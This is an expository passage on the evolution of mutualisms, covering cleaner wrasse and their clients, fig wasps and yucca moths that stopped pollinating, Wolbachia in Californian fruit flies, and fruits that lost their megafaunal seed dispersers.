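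Biologists who study cleaner fish call a bite of mucus cheating. This use of the word is looser than the definition given earlier, and a bite of mucus doesn't by itself make the wrasse a parasite. Suppose each parasite removed benefits the client by 1 unit and each bite of mucus harms it by 2. If a wrasse takes eight parasites and two bites of mucus, the client gains 4 units overall (8 − 4 = +4). If it takes six parasites and four bites, the client loses 2 units (6 − 8 = −2).

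The client breaks even when one bite in three is mucus. But if its parasites do little damage, so that losing one is worth only 0.25, it breaks even at one in nine. The same rate of cheating can therefore occur in a mutualism or in a parasitism.

### Chasing and leaving

A predatory client can eat a wrasse that bites it, and wrasse almost always cooperate with predators. Most clients can't eat the wrasse, and how they respond to a bite depends on how far they travel. Visitors are large fish whose home ranges include several cleaning stations, so after a bite they swim off and use another station next time. Residents can reach only one station, so they chase the wrasse instead.

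In *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, Bshary and Grutter (2005) tested whether either response changes what a wrasse eats. They caught 24 wrasse and offered them plastic plates with seven pieces of prawn and seven of a mixture of prawn and fish flakes. On average, prawn made up 91 per cent of the first seven pieces a wrasse ate, so prawn could stand in for mucus and the flake mixture for parasites.

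The researchers then trained the wrasse in three groups of eight, over six sessions. In the control group, they did not move the plate in response to what a wrasse ate. In the second group, they used a lever to pull the plate away for a minute after a wrasse ate prawn. In the third, they instead used the lever to chase the wrasse with the plate for a second or two. Eating flakes had no bad consequences in any group.

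In a final test, the plate did not react to any of the fish. The control group's first seven pieces were all prawn, up from 92 per cent before training. Both of the other groups ate significantly less prawn than before training. Cleaner fish make decisions during more than 2,000 visits a day, so they get a lot of practice at this kind of learning, which may be why six sessions were enough.

The evidence for leaving is clearer than the evidence for chasing. When a wrasse in the chased group ate a second piece of prawn, the researchers chased it again and then removed the plate until the next session, two hours later. The wrasse may therefore have been learning to avoid losing food as much as being chased. In the wild, chasing helps a resident client only if the wrasse treats that client better next time. This is plausible, since Bshary and Grutter cite experimental evidence that wrasse can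 recognise individual clients. Writers have since drawn on this policing of cleaners by their clients in arguments about smartphones.

Wild wrasse also tend to serve visitors before residents, but visitors are bigger and often carry more parasites, so a wrasse might choose them for the food. Bshary and Grutter (2002) removed this difference by using plates with equal amounts of food. If a wrasse ignored a "resident" plate, they left it in place or brought it back later, but they took ignored "choosy" plates away and did not return them. The wrasse soon learned to go to the choosy plates first.

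A client's threat to leave may grow stronger during a visit. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* models a client that can swim off after every bite. As the wrasse removes parasites, the remaining ones become harder to find and mucus becomes more tempting. But the client also has less to gain by staying, so it should be less willing to tolerate a bite. According to the title, cooperation increases, which implies that the client's readiness to leave matters more than the wrasse's growing temptation. The model covers only clients that can swim off, so it doesn't show how a wrasse should treat a resident that can only chase it.

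### Where parasites are scarce

Caribbean cleaning gobies play a similar role but have different food preferences. *Lack of strategic service provisioning by Pederson's cleaner shrimp* notes that the gobies prefer parasites to mucus. It argues that they should therefore start every visit cooperatively and eat scales or other tissue only when parasites are scarce. Their clients have less need to police them, but the benefit of a visit depends more directly on the supply of parasites.

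Cheney and Côté (2005), in *Mutualism or parasitism*, studied the goby *Elacatinus evelynae* and one of its clients, the longfin damselfish, at sites across their shared range. The outcome of cleaning varied between sites with the number of parasites available. This is context dependence in the strict sense, as with the plant and its fungus in rich soil. The goby's client may be worse off than the plant, though, because a shortage of parasites reduces the benefit of cleaning and gives the goby a reason to take more of the client's own tissue.

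It is less certain that gobies ever do damselfish net harm. The benefit of cleaning can be twice as large in places with many parasites, such as Puerto Rico, but even there each fish has only about two fewer parasites, each a millimetre long. That could still matter if the parasites carry blood diseases. But to be cleaned, a damselfish has to leave its territory undefended, and it may meet a predator on the way. Clients with few parasites still visit gobies, though less often, which suggests that losing a little mucus does them little harm. To settle the question, researchers would have to remove gobies from sites with few parasites and see whether the damselfish then grew or survived better.

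Cleaners can also eat food that doesn't come from clients. Bluestreak wrasse normally get all their food by cleaning, but Dunkley, Ward and colleagues (2020), in *To clean or not to clean*, found that adults and juveniles in a Great Barrier Reef lagoon that the tide cuts off from the sea cleaned only part-time and also pecked at coral. A wrasse with another source of food has less to lose when a client swims away, so clients may have less control over it. But if it stops cleaning altogether, the mutualism ends in abandonment rather than exploitation.

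### Lizard Island after the cyclones and bleaching

A visitor's threat to leave works only if another cleaner is within reach. Events at Lizard Island, on the northern Great Barrier Reef, let researchers see what happens when none is. Triki's *The Cognitive Ecology of the Cleaner Fish Labroides dimidiatus* (2019) includes a before-and-after study of two reefs there, which she and three colleagues had published in 2018. Cyclones struck one reef in 2014 and 2015, and unusually warm water bleached corals on both in early 2016.

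The team counted fish along ten 30-metre strips on each reef and filmed eight wrasse per reef for half an hour each. They compared the results from June 2016 with counts and films made in 2011 on one reef and in 2014 on the other. Cleaner density had fallen by 80 per cent and large-client density by about 57 per cent, so each remaining wrasse had, on average, roughly twice as many large clients as before.

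The wrasse now spent more of their time cleaning, mostly because they served large clients more often. Visitors more often arrived while the wrasse was busy or at the same time as another client. Yet a much smaller share of visitors swam off when the wrasse served the other client first. The next station was farther away, and the wrasse there was more likely to be busy too.

#### Two tests of strategy

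The team also caught wrasse from these reefs and gave them two tests, again using plates in place of clients. The first tested whether a wrasse behaves better when another client is watching. In the wild, a waiting client may leave if it sees the wrasse cheat. Each plate held two pieces of prawn and two of flakes, and the researchers took everything away as soon as the wrasse ate any prawn. With a single plate, the most it could eat was two flakes and then one prawn. With a second plate present, it could eat four flakes and one prawn, but only if it didn't eat the prawn on the first plate.

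The second test was about whom to serve first. Two plates each held one piece of prawn. If the wrasse began with the "resident" plate, the researchers removed the "visitor" plate, so the wrasse got one piece instead of two. Each wrasse had up to 200 trials to learn to start with the visitor plate, and then to learn the reverse after the plates swapped roles.

Wrasse caught after the disturbances did worse on both tests than wrasse caught before them. They adjusted less to the second plate, and fewer learned to start with the visitor.

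Competition among cleaners offers a good explanation. On a reef with many cleaners, a wrasse that keeps a visitor waiting or bites one client in front of another loses meals to its neighbours and can learn from this. On a reef with few cleaners, the visitor waits, so the wrasse loses no meal. Wrasse that do badly on these tests may therefore be behaving in a way that suits their reef. In a later chapter, Triki found that wrasse whose strategies suited their own reef, whether simple or sophisticated, had relatively larger forebrains.

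Other explanations are possible. Less strategic wrasse might settle or survive better where cleaners are few. Young wrasse might have grown up without ever seeing a visitor leave. Or the heat might have done lasting damage to their brains. Heat is less likely to be the main cause, because the water had cooled to its normal winter temperature by the time the team caught the wrasse, and an earlier study had found similarly poor scores at a site with few cleaners that had suffered no such disturbance. At the reef the cyclones had missed, conditions had changed only about four months before the tests. Wrasse can live up to five years, so many of those tested there were probably adults in 2014 or soon after, and would have had to change their behaviour rather than grow up with it.

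The comparison is limited because the team tested different individuals before and after, and had no undamaged reef as a control. Earlier researchers had also run the reputation test for 20 or 30 rounds, compared with five in 2016, although previous results suggested that wrasse don't improve with practice on it. Triki and her colleagues analysed several years of data and found that the density of cleaners was the main predictor of strategic behaviour. Reefs with many cleaners also had many large clients, so the number of clients per cleaner could not explain the pattern well. Strategic behaviour seems to depend instead on how many rivals a wrasse has nearby.

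#### Whether scarce cleaners cheat more

The team did not measure cheating on the reefs, so the study doesn't show whether wrasse bit their clients more often after the disturbances. In most markets, a scarce service becomes more expensive, but *The interplay between satiation and temptation* describes cleaner fish as a notable exception. When cleaners are scarce, their clients should tolerate more biting. But each cleaner also has more clients to feed on, and an extra bite of mucus may be worth less to a well-fed wrasse. Cheating rises if the clients' tolerance grows faster than the value of mucus falls, and declines if it grows more slowly.

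When a reef loses most of its cleaners, visiting fish have to swim farther to find a replacement, which makes it harder for them to be choosy. In the evolutionary model by Jäger and colleagues, this added difficulty could turn a mutualism into parasitism, but nobody has shown that this happened at Lizard Island. Triki and her colleagues expect the wrasse's old behaviour to return if the number of cleaners recovers, because they think the behaviour is learned.

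A more recent field experiment supports this expectation over a short period. In *Response and Plasticity of a Cleaning Mutualism*, researchers reduced cleaners' access to live habitat. Within 11 days, the cleaners were cleaning less often, for shorter periods and less selectively, and clients were posing for them at a different rate. Once the researchers restored access, cleaners and clients resumed their earlier behaviour. But 11 days is too short for cleaners to die out or for a new generation to grow up, and either could delay recovery on a reef that a cyclone has flattened.

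### Reefs without cleaners

A client may meet a cleaner dozens of times a day, and the benefit of losing many parasites could easily outweigh the harm from a few bites of mucus. Yet many biologists have concluded from cheating in single encounters that cleaning can be parasitic. *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales*, a recent review, calls cleaning a classic mutualism–parasitism continuum.

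*Do cleaning organisms reduce the stress response of client reef fish?* describes how the first attempts to measure the net effect of cleaners by removing them gave contradictory results. In one, a researcher removed every known cleaner from some reefs. Within days many fish had left, and those that stayed often had fungal infections. But the study had no control reefs, and several attempts to repeat it failed. Some biologists then suggested that clients gain only a pleasant touch from cleaners, because a wrasse brushes them with its fins almost constantly as it works. If so, the fact that clients queue for cleaning is not evidence that it does them any good.

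A much longer experiment at Lizard Island has since made that view hard to defend. *Access to Cleaning Services Alters Fish Physiology* describes how, in September 2000, researchers removed all the cleaner wrasse from some of 18 small, isolated reefs and left them on the others. About every three months, they removed any new wrasse that had settled on the cleared reefs.

*Long-Term Effects of the Cleaner Fish Labroides dimidiatus* reports that, after several years, the reefs without cleaner wrasse had 66 per cent fewer surgeonfish. Surgeonfish are visitors that move between reefs, so part of this difference could come from fish choosing reefs with cleaners rather than from deaths on reefs without them. Resident damselfish, which rarely move between reefs, provide better evidence of a benefit to individuals. They were smaller on the reefs without wrasse, so they apparently gained more from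 losing parasites than they lost in mucus eaten by the wrasse.

The removal experiment's result is an average over several years of mostly ordinary conditions. Some client species might gain nothing, and a client with hardly any parasites might be worse off on a particular day. Body size is also only one part of fitness. Still, the result limits how much weight to give to cheating, because it includes both the harm from every bite and the benefit of every parasite removed.

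Cleaners may also affect fish that are not their usual clients. Obst, Vetter and Gunn (2026), in *Marine cleaning stations as hotspots for cryptobenthic reef fish*, link cleaning stations with small fish that live hidden on the reef floor. The hidden fish may benefit from the cleaners, or both may prefer the same sort of place. Removing the cleaners would help to distinguish these explanations.

By 2017, bleaching had removed the wrasse from four of the nine control reefs in the long experiment. *Fluctuations in coral reef fish densities after environmental disturbances* reports that other fish around the island had also declined, by 68 per cent, but it had no data on the coral and so could not determine how much of the decline came from lost habitat. If the surviving fish on those four reefs respond like the fish on reefs where researchers removed the wrasse, they will do worse without cleaning.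 The mutualism would then be lost without becoming parasitic, and present evidence supports this danger to reef fish better than the danger of wrasse cheating more.

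## Pollinators that stop pollinating: figs and yuccas

Fig trees can't set seed without the wasps that pollinate them, and nearly all yuccas depend on moths in the same way. The insects are just as dependent, because their young develop only inside the plants' flowers or fruit. A few of these wasps and moths evolved from pollinators but no longer pollinate, and their host plants survive. Biologists had long expected that if either partner stopped cooperating, both would die out.

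### Pollinating and laying eggs in one visit

A fig is a hollow ball lined with tiny flowers. Jandér and Herre (2010), in *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, describe how a female wasp crawls in, lays eggs in some of the flowers, pollinates those and others, and dies there. Each flower then produces either a seed or a single wasp. The young wasps mate inside the fig, and the females pick up pollen before flying to another tree. The tree therefore reproduces through both its own seeds and the pollen the young females carry away. About half of fig species work this way. In the others, seeds and wasps develop on separate trees.

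Some figs are pollinated passively, because their large male flowers shed so much pollen that a departing wasp can't avoid carrying it. In active pollination, the wasp gathers pollen with her front legs, stores it in pockets on her body and later places it on the flowers of another fig. The tree can then make far less pollen, but the wasp spends 2 to 5 per cent of her time inside the new fig depositing it. She could still lay her eggs if she skipped any of these steps.

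A female yucca moth also pollinates actively. *Yuccas, Yucca Moths, and Coevolution* (Pellmyr 2003) reports that she collects pollen with tentacles on her mouthparts and carries it under her head in a ball that can weigh nearly a tenth as much as she does. In most species, she cuts into a flower's ovary, lays an egg, then climbs to the tip of the flower's female part and pushes pollen into it. Her larvae eat some of the resulting seeds. In *Tegeticula yuccasella*, the best-studied species, she almost always pollinates after laying her first egg in a flower but does so less and less often after later ones.

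A yucca's gains and losses from its moths can both be counted in seeds. If a pollinated flower makes 200 seeds and the moth's larvae eat 30, the plant gains 170. It would still gain 10 if they ate 190, because without the moth it would have none. A pollinating moth is therefore a mutualist as long as any seeds survive, whereas a moth that lays eggs without pollinating can only reduce the number of seeds.

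### Fig wasps without pollen

Jandér and Herre measured what happens to a wasp that fails to pollinate, using four actively and two passively pollinated fig species in Panama. They opened nearly ripe figs before the females had emerged and removed the male flowers, which gave them wasps without pollen. They then put one wasp, with or without pollen, into each experimental fig and kept other insects out. A tree can abort an unpollinated fig, which kills all the larvae inside, or keep it but produce fewer wasps from it. The two penalties multiply:

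relative fitness = relative chance that the fig matures × relative number of offspring if it does

In *Ficus citrifolia*, unpollinated figs were only 2.8 per cent as likely to mature as pollinated ones, and those that matured produced 4.9 per cent as many wasps. A wasp without pollen therefore had about 0.14 per cent (0.028 × 0.049) of a normal wasp's reproductive success. The researchers also caught wild wasps and checked them for pollen.

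| Fig species | Success of a lone wasp without pollen | Wild wasps that were alone in their fig | Wild wasps without pollen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F. citrifolia* (active) | 0.14% | 52% | 0.3% |
| *F. nymphaefolia* (active) | 16% | 24% | 0.3% |
| *F. obtusifolia* (active) | 44% | 71% | 1.0% |
| *F. popenoei* (active) | 67% | 7% | 5.0% |
| *F. maxima* and *F. insipida* (passive) | No detectable loss | Not measured | 0% |

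The passively pollinated figs imposed no sanctions, and all 2,151 wild wasps caught at them carried pollen. This makes sense if those wasps gain nothing by arriving without it. Among the actively pollinated figs, wasps without pollen were more common where sanctions were weaker. The correlation was almost perfect (−0.996), but it is based on four species, and much of the contrast comes from *F. popenoei*.

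*F. popenoei* also differs from the other figs in that its wasps are rarely alone in a fig, which could weaken its sanctions further. As Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012) point out, if the tree penalises whole figs, a wasp without pollen can gain by sharing one with a pollinator, as poor rhizobia do in a shared nodule. If sharing removed the penalty completely, the average wasp without pollen would lose 52 per cent of her success in *F. citrifolia* but only about 2 per cent in *F. popenoei*. That loss could easily be less than she gains by not pollinating.

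Counting offspring may understate the penalty. Jandér et al. (2016) found that wasps from unpollinated figs are also smaller, which can reduce their mother's fitness by up to a further 80 per cent. *Discriminative host sanctions in a fig-wasp mutualism* (2014) reports that in *F. racemosa*, the losses inside unpollinated figs start soon after egg-laying and fall on daughters, the sex that leaves to breed elsewhere.

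These experiments show that, in most of the actively pollinated figs tested, selection now acts against wasps that arrive without pollen. They don't show how much a wasp gains by not pollinating, because the researchers removed the pollen. Jandér and Herre did not know whether wild wasps without pollen had inherited the trait or benefited from it. Some may have failed to find pollen.

If a wasp fails to pollinate a fig by accident, the tree can still benefit from keeping the fig. It makes no seeds, but the young wasps that develop inside can carry its pollen to other trees. If they inherit the failure to collect pollen, the tree loses this benefit too.

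### Which flowers a yucca drops

A yucca produces many more flowers than it can turn into fruit and drops the rest, along with any eggs inside them. In 1994, Olle Pellmyr and Chad Huth reported that yuccas were much less likely to keep a flower if it contained many moth eggs, and more likely to keep it if moths had pollinated it many times. In an invented example, a yucca keeps 20 per cent of flowers with four eggs and 5 per cent of those with twelve. On average, 0.8 eggs per four-egg flower and 0.6 eggs per twelve-egg flower escape being dropped, so a moth that lays three times as many eggs in a flower has fewer offspring.

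Yuccas also drop flowers for reasons other than getting rid of bad moths, so a moth that pollinates well and lays few eggs can still lose them all. Huth and Pellmyr (1997), in *Non-random fruit retention in Yucca filamentosa*, attributed 37 per cent of lost flowers to beetles and found that a flower's position also affected its chance of being retained. In another yucca, according to *Presence of fruits decreases probability of retaining flowers*, flowers that open after fruit has begun to form are less likely to survive. Yuccas also tend to drop flowers pollinated with their own pollen.

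Sanctions can still work despite such losses, provided the losses fall equally on good and bad moths. Flower sharing is a more serious problem, because a yucca that drops an overloaded flower also kills the eggs of any moth that laid only a few there. *T. yuccasella* females partly avoid this by marking flowers with a scent. Later visitors are less likely to use a marked flower, and the second female typically lays about half as many eggs as the first.

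One pollinating moth, *T. cassandra*, lays its eggs less than a millimetre beneath the surface without damaging the ovules, the parts that become seeds. The yucca doesn't selectively drop flowers that contain many of these eggs. Only 5 to 11 per cent of the eggs produce larvae that survive to leave the fruit, so something other than selective flower drop must protect the seeds. Bronstein and Ziv (1997) describe other features that limit losses in yuccas, including infertile seeds and membranes that confine the larvae to part of the fruit.

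### Moths that wait for the fruit

Two yucca moths, *T. intermedia* and *T. corruptrix*, don't pollinate. Pellmyr, Leebens-Mack and Huth (1996), in *Non-mutualistic yucca moths and their evolutionary consequences*, showed that they descend from moths that did. In an evolutionary tree built from the DNA of living species, each non-pollinator falls on a separate branch among the pollinators. The simplest explanation is that their ancestors pollinated and each lineage lost the behaviour independently. Pellmyr's review dates both losses to about 1.3 million years ago, give or take 0.9 million, so losing the behaviour did not quickly lead to extinction.

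Pellmyr argues that the moths began laying their eggs later before they stopped pollinating. Because a yucca drops flowers overloaded with eggs within days of pollination, most pollinators can't use a large share of its seeds. A moth that waits until the yucca has finished dropping flowers can lay eggs in the fruit without risking their loss in this way. *Phytophagous insect oviposition shifts in response to probability of flower abortion* notes that *T. corruptrix* usually lays its eggs more than two weeks after pollination.

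The yucca moth *Tegeticula intermedia* lays its eggs in young fruit, so it depends on another insect to pollinate the flower first. Its closest living relative is *T. cassandra*, which shares part of its range with *T. yuccasella*. Pellmyr suggests that where these ranges overlapped, some ancestors of *T. intermedia* began laying eggs in young fruit from flowers that *T. yuccasella* had pollinated. The females already had an egg-laying organ that worked in either flowers or young fruit. Once they used only fruit, carrying pollen brought no benefit, and they lost both the behaviour and the mouthparts for it.

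On this account, the yucca's sanctions helped make exploitation possible by leaving many seeds uneaten in the fruit. The account fits the evolutionary tree and the moths' anatomy, but nobody observed the change, and the tree can't show which step came first.

In one study of *Yucca filamentosa* that Pellmyr cites, moths destroyed three times as many seeds in populations with both pollinating and non-pollinating moths as in populations with only pollinators. Biologists call the non-pollinators cheaters, but the stricter definition given earlier requires evidence that they have higher fitness than the moths that cooperate. Pellmyr acknowledges that researchers lack this evidence, mainly because they can't follow a moth through her life as she flies between plants.

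Other pollinators can also make an insect less valuable to a plant without any evolution. Females of *Greya politella*, a relative of the yucca moths, pollinate small woodland flowers as they lay eggs in them. They are very effective on each visit, but at one site in Washington State, bees and flies visited so often that the moths accounted for only 0.8 to 2 per cent of the seeds, and their overall effect on seed production was undetectable. Where bees and flies are rare, the same moth could be an important mutualist.

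### A fig with weak sanctions

In Yunnan, China, *Ficus microcarpa* hosts two closely related wasps. *Eupristina verticillata* is a competent pollinator, while an unnamed *Eupristina* species enters the figs and lays eggs but lacks the behaviour and body parts needed to pollinate. In *The evolution of parasitism from mutualism in wasps pollinating the fig*, Zhang, Jandér, Huang and colleagues (2021) concluded that the second wasp descends from a pollinator and is a true cheater. They found that these trees impose little or no sanction on wasps that fail to pollinate, and proposed that this had allowed pollination to disappear.

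Yanqiong Peng, one of the researchers, told the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2021) that this loss was independent of an earlier known case in wasps of the related *Ficus altissima*. Another non-pollinating wasp lives in *F. sycomorus*. In 2010, Jandér and Herre predicted that *F. altissima* and *F. sycomorus* would have weak sanctions, and *F. microcarpa* fits the same idea.

A news release, *Punishment enforces cooperation in the fig-wasp mutualism* (2021), calls the Yunnan fig the exception that proves the rule, which claims too much for one case. Jandér and Herre list an earlier experiment on *F. microcarpa* in which wasps without pollen had about half the normal success, although it used only 23 figs and the difference could have been chance (P = 0.07). Sanctions may vary between populations of the same fig. A test on living trees also can't show how strong the sanctions were when the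 wasp's ancestors stopped pollinating.

The evolutionary trees, by contrast, show that lineages have stopped pollinating, but not what selection favoured at the time. They also leave out any lineage that stopped pollinating and soon died out with its host. Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by measuring sanctions in many populations of *F. microcarpa*, with and without the cheater, and in other figs whose wasps no longer pollinate.

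### Why dependence does not prevent cheating

Like a bacterium that stops fixing nitrogen in a shared legume, a wasp that skips pollination gets all of the benefit but shares the harm with every other wasp that uses the tree. The resulting shortage of new trees comes years later and affects the descendants of all the wasps, including those that pollinated. Dependence on the tree makes this eventual loss worse, but it doesn't give an individual wasp a reason to pollinate now. Sanctions give her one because they leave her with fewer offspring if she doesn't pollinate.

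Without sanctions, a cheater that replaced the only pollinator would eventually destroy its own host. This is less likely where two pollinators share a plant, since one can stop pollinating while the other continues. Pellmyr counted at least five cases of two pollinating moth species sharing a yucca species in all or part of its range. In *Y. filamentosa*, researchers found no sign that larvae of the non-pollinating *T. intermedia* compete with those of *T. yuccasella*, so the exploiter does not necessarily drive out the pollinator it relies on. The two non-pollinating moth species use four and six yucca species, whereas most pollinators use only one, so they could survive the loss of a single host.

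Even a plant with only one pollinator can sometimes survive exploitation. In *Ecological Dynamics of Mutualist/Antagonist Communities*, Bronstein, Wilson and Morris simulated plants and seed-eating pollinators that could not live without each other, and found that the pair could persist alongside exploiters.

Figs may also benefit from the parasitic wasps that attack their pollinators. In many fig species, pollinator wasps develop mostly in the inner flowers and seeds in the outer ones. Dunn, Segar and colleagues (2008), in *A Role for Parasites in Stabilising the Fig-Pollinator Mutualism*, propose that parasitic wasps help maintain this pattern. Many of these parasites lay their eggs through the fig's wall, so pollinator larvae near the wall are in more danger. A pollinator that avoids laying eggs in the outer flowers protects her young and leaves those flowers to produce seeds.

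Plants could cheat too, by accepting pollination and then killing the larvae. Pellmyr describes a population of *Yucca baccata* in which many plants bore fruit with no sign of larval damage, though nobody had shown that the plants were responsible. If every plant of one yucca species in an area killed the larvae, its moths could survive there only by breeding on another species.

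## Historical records: Wolbachia and fruits that lost their dispersers

Evolutionary trees date the yucca moths' loss of pollination only to within about a million years. Measurements made while a partnership is changing are far more precise, but rare. One of the best sets concerns *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of many insects and their relatives. Biologists found that it reduced the number of eggs laid by Californian fruit flies in the late 1980s but increased it when they measured again after 2000.

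### How the bacterium spreads while doing harm

A female fly passes *Wolbachia* to her young through her eggs. Males don't pass it on, but infected males help it spread through an effect called cytoplasmic incompatibility. When an infected male mates with an uninfected female, many of her eggs die. An infected female's eggs hatch normally whichever male fertilises them, so infected females produce a larger share of the next generation.

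*A Re-Examination of Wolbachia-Induced Cytoplasmic Incompatibility in California Drosophila simulans* describes how researchers discovered the infection in this fly in the 1980s. When they crossed males from Riverside, in southern California, with females from Watsonville, further north, few eggs hatched. Eggs from the reverse cross hatched in normal numbers. Infected females also laid fewer eggs in the laboratory.

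Whether a harmful *Wolbachia* infection spreads depends on how common it already is. Weeks, Turelli and colleagues (2007), in *From Parasite to Mutualist*, estimate that in the wild, when an infected male mates with an uninfected female, about 45 per cent fewer eggs hatch than in other matings. Suppose that infected females lay 10 per cent fewer eggs and that all their young inherit the bacterium. The infection then spreads only if more than about 22 per cent of males carry it (0.10 ÷ 0.45), because below that level uninfected females lose fewer eggs than infected ones. If a tenth of males carry it, uninfected females lose an average of 4.5 per cent of their eggs and the infection dies out, whereas if half do, they lose 22.5 per cent and it spreads. In California the infection spread more than 700 kilometres north within a decade.

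Above that threshold, an infected female leaves more offspring than an uninfected neighbour even though she lays fewer eggs. A strict comparison of life with and without the partner would therefore count *Wolbachia* as a benefit to her. But it protects her only from harm caused by *Wolbachia* in males, and a population without *Wolbachia* would have neither that harm nor the reduced egg-laying. Weeks and colleagues describe the early infection as parasitic based on the number of eggs laid, which doesn't account for this protection.

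### From fewer eggs to more

Weeks and colleagues cured some flies of Wolbachia with an antibiotic and compared their egg counts with those of infected flies from the same family lines. In the earlier experiments, infected females had laid 19.4 per cent fewer eggs than uninfected ones. Among flies collected at Irvine in 2004, infected females laid 10.4 per cent more (plausible range 2.6 to 18.2). The advantage varied between lines, and only 3 of the 11 showed it clearly on their own.

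The shift took less than 20 years. Weeks and colleagues tested four explanations that did not involve the bacterium evolving.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory methods had changed | Retest a line kept since 1988 | Infected females still laid fewer eggs |
| The antibiotic had harmed the cured flies | Interbreed cured and infected flies, then compare their daughters | Infected daughters still laid about 10% more eggs |
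| The flies had evolved | Swap the bacteria of 1988 and 2004 flies | Egg numbers depended on the bacterium, not the fly |
| A different strain had invaded | Cross flies carrying old and new bacteria, and compare two bacterial genes | Eggs hatched normally, and the genes were identical |

The swap was possible because mothers pass the bacterium to their offspring. The researchers mated females carrying one bacterium with males from the other line, and repeated this with their daughters for five generations. Each generation halved the original females' remaining genes, leaving about 3 per cent, while the bacterium passed down unchanged. The researchers used the Irvine line with the largest advantage as the modern line, so the result shows where the effect came from in a favourable case. They also put 20 of the Irvine bacteria into flies with largely similar genes. Egg numbers still differed,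 which suggests that improved and unimproved bacteria coexisted.

The evidence against an invading strain is good but less complete. The two gene fragments total 1,329 DNA letters, a tiny part of the genome, and a close relative of the old strain might have matched it in both. Such takeovers do happen. In *Rapid Sequential Spread of Two Wolbachia Variants in Drosophila simulans*, Kriesner, Hoffmann and colleagues (2013) describe one variant spreading after another in this fly species. In *Population genomics of Wolbachia and mtDNA in Drosophila simulans from California*, Signor (2017) later found little genetic variation in the Californian bacteria and a family tree that points to a single recent origin. That fits evolution within one strain, though an invader that had completely displaced its predecessor could leave the same pattern.

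The benefit is also less certain outside the laboratory. Weeks and colleagues had no new egg counts from wild-caught females, so they used nine older comparisons. In the four from 1988 and 1989, infected females laid an average of 8 per cent fewer eggs than uninfected ones. In the five from 1992 and 1993, infected females laid an average of 3 per cent more. The difference between the two periods could be due to chance (P = 0.06) or to location, since the earlier flies came from mountains in the south and the later ones from around Davis in the north.

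The bacterium had become more useful to the females that carried it, but cytoplasmic incompatibility had not weakened. In the laboratory, uninfected females that mated with young infected males still lost 92 per cent of their eggs.

### Why maternal inheritance favours a benefit

Among infected flies, variants of the bacterium compete to leave the most copies. Each variant's success is proportional to:

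F × (1 − μ)

where F is the number of eggs its host lays, relative to an uninfected female, and μ is the share of those eggs that fail to inherit the bacterium. A variant that makes its host lay 5 per cent more eggs leaves 5 per cent more copies of itself. The jellyfish algae that could pass only from parent to offspring also turned out less harmful than those that spread between unrelated hosts.

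The strength of cytoplasmic incompatibility doesn't appear in the formula. Killing uninfected females' eggs helps every compatible variant equally, so a variant that kills more of them gains no advantage over the others. This explains why egg numbers could change while incompatibility stayed the same. Transmission had less room to improve, because μ in the wild was already about 0.04 and halving it would raise a variant's success by only about 2 per cent.

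Small advantages add up quickly in flies, which had about 200 generations between 1988 and 2002. If a variant has an advantage of s, its ratio to the other variants grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. If one infected fly in 20,000 carried an improved variant in 1988, an advantage of 5 per cent would raise that share to 46 per cent after 200 generations. With an advantage of 1 per cent, only about 1 in 2,700 would carry it, and with 15 per cent, the old variant would have vanished long before 2002. Weeks and colleagues found a mixture, so they estimated the advantage in the wild at around 5 per cent.

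Maternal inheritance doesn't guarantee this outcome, because selection acts on F and μ together. If μ is 0.045 and F is 1, the usual variant scores 0.955. A variant that reached every egg but cut egg numbers by 3 per cent would score 0.97 and replace it, leaving the flies worse off. Variants may also compete inside a single fly, which the formula doesn't account for. Males don't pass the bacterium on, so selection among its variants doesn't protect them, and an infected male still loses offspring whenever he mates with an uninfected female.

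### Fruits that rot under the tree

*Wolbachia* changed while its host was still available. Some plants, in contrast, lost their partner but kept a trait that had served it, even though the trait takes resources to produce. Biologists call such traits anachronisms.

Janzen and Martin (1982) observed in *Neotropical Anachronisms* that many trees in the lowland forests of Costa Rica drop large, nutritious fruits that no native animal eats in quantity, so most of the crop rots. Roughly 10,000 years ago, more than 15 genera of large plant-eating mammals died out in Central America, including native horses, giant ground sloths and the elephant-like gomphotheres. They proposed that these animals had swallowed the fruits and carried the seeds away in their guts.

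They listed 11 features of such plants. The fruits are large, don't split open, and fall at or before ripeness, which suits animals that feed on the ground. Hard coats or nuts usually protect the seeds from teeth. The fruits resemble those that large mammals eat in Africa, and imported horses, pigs and cattle eat them eagerly. In one Costa Rican province, at least 39 species of trees and large shrubs fitted the description.

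The paper's best-known passage is a reconstruction in which gomphotheres eat 5,000 palm fruits a day and then vanish, after which beetles destroy the seeds that pile up beneath each palm. Janzen directly observed horses eating the fruit of the jicaro tree. Europeans had brought horses back to Central America about 400 years earlier. A horse has to bite with a force of about 200 kilograms to break the fruit's shell. A herd of 17 ate 666 fruits in a day, and about 97 per cent of the intact seeds washed from their dung germinated. Young jicaro trees were common where horses grazed and extremely rare where they didn't, even among dense stands of adult trees.

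In one part of Uganda's Kibale Forest, hunters had killed all the elephants, and the fruits of the tree *Balanites wilsoniana* lay rotting on the ground. Where elephants were numerous, they had eaten every fallen fruit. These observations show that large mammals can be important to such trees, but not that the Costa Rican fruits evolved for gomphotheres.

### Howe's critique and a stricter definition

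Janzen and Martin acknowledged a simpler explanation, that these trees might never have been closely adapted to particular animals and that seed dispersal might just be wasteful. The ecologist Henry Howe had suggested something like this for a tree in Panama. In 1985 he published a critique of the gomphothere idea. Guimarães, Galetti and Jordano (2008), in *Seed Dispersal Anachronisms*, quote his view that the idea's ecological and evolutionary assumptions "need rethinking", though he expected the debate to produce a refined version.

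Guimarães and colleagues trace the dispute to imprecise definitions and a lack of specific predictions. Many plants on the original list have living dispersers, such as monkeys, rodents, bats or large birds. Some of the 11 features are also partly circular as evidence, since one reason a fruit counts as anachronistic is that it now rots.

To avoid this circularity, the team took its criteria from the fruits that African elephants eat. It counted two types of fleshy fruit as "megafaunal": those 4 to 10 centimetres across with no more than five large seeds, and those over 10 centimetres across with more than 100 small ones. The team had in mind animals weighing over 1,000 kilograms. By these criteria, 103 of the 1,361 species in the data had megafaunal fruit. Such species made up 30 per cent of the 147 species at a site in the Pantanal, a vast Brazilian wetland, but 13 per cent of the 246 fleshy-fruited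 trees at a rainforest site near the Atlantic coast. The sampling was not systematic, so the overall figure of 8 per cent is a poor guide to the whole Brazilian flora.

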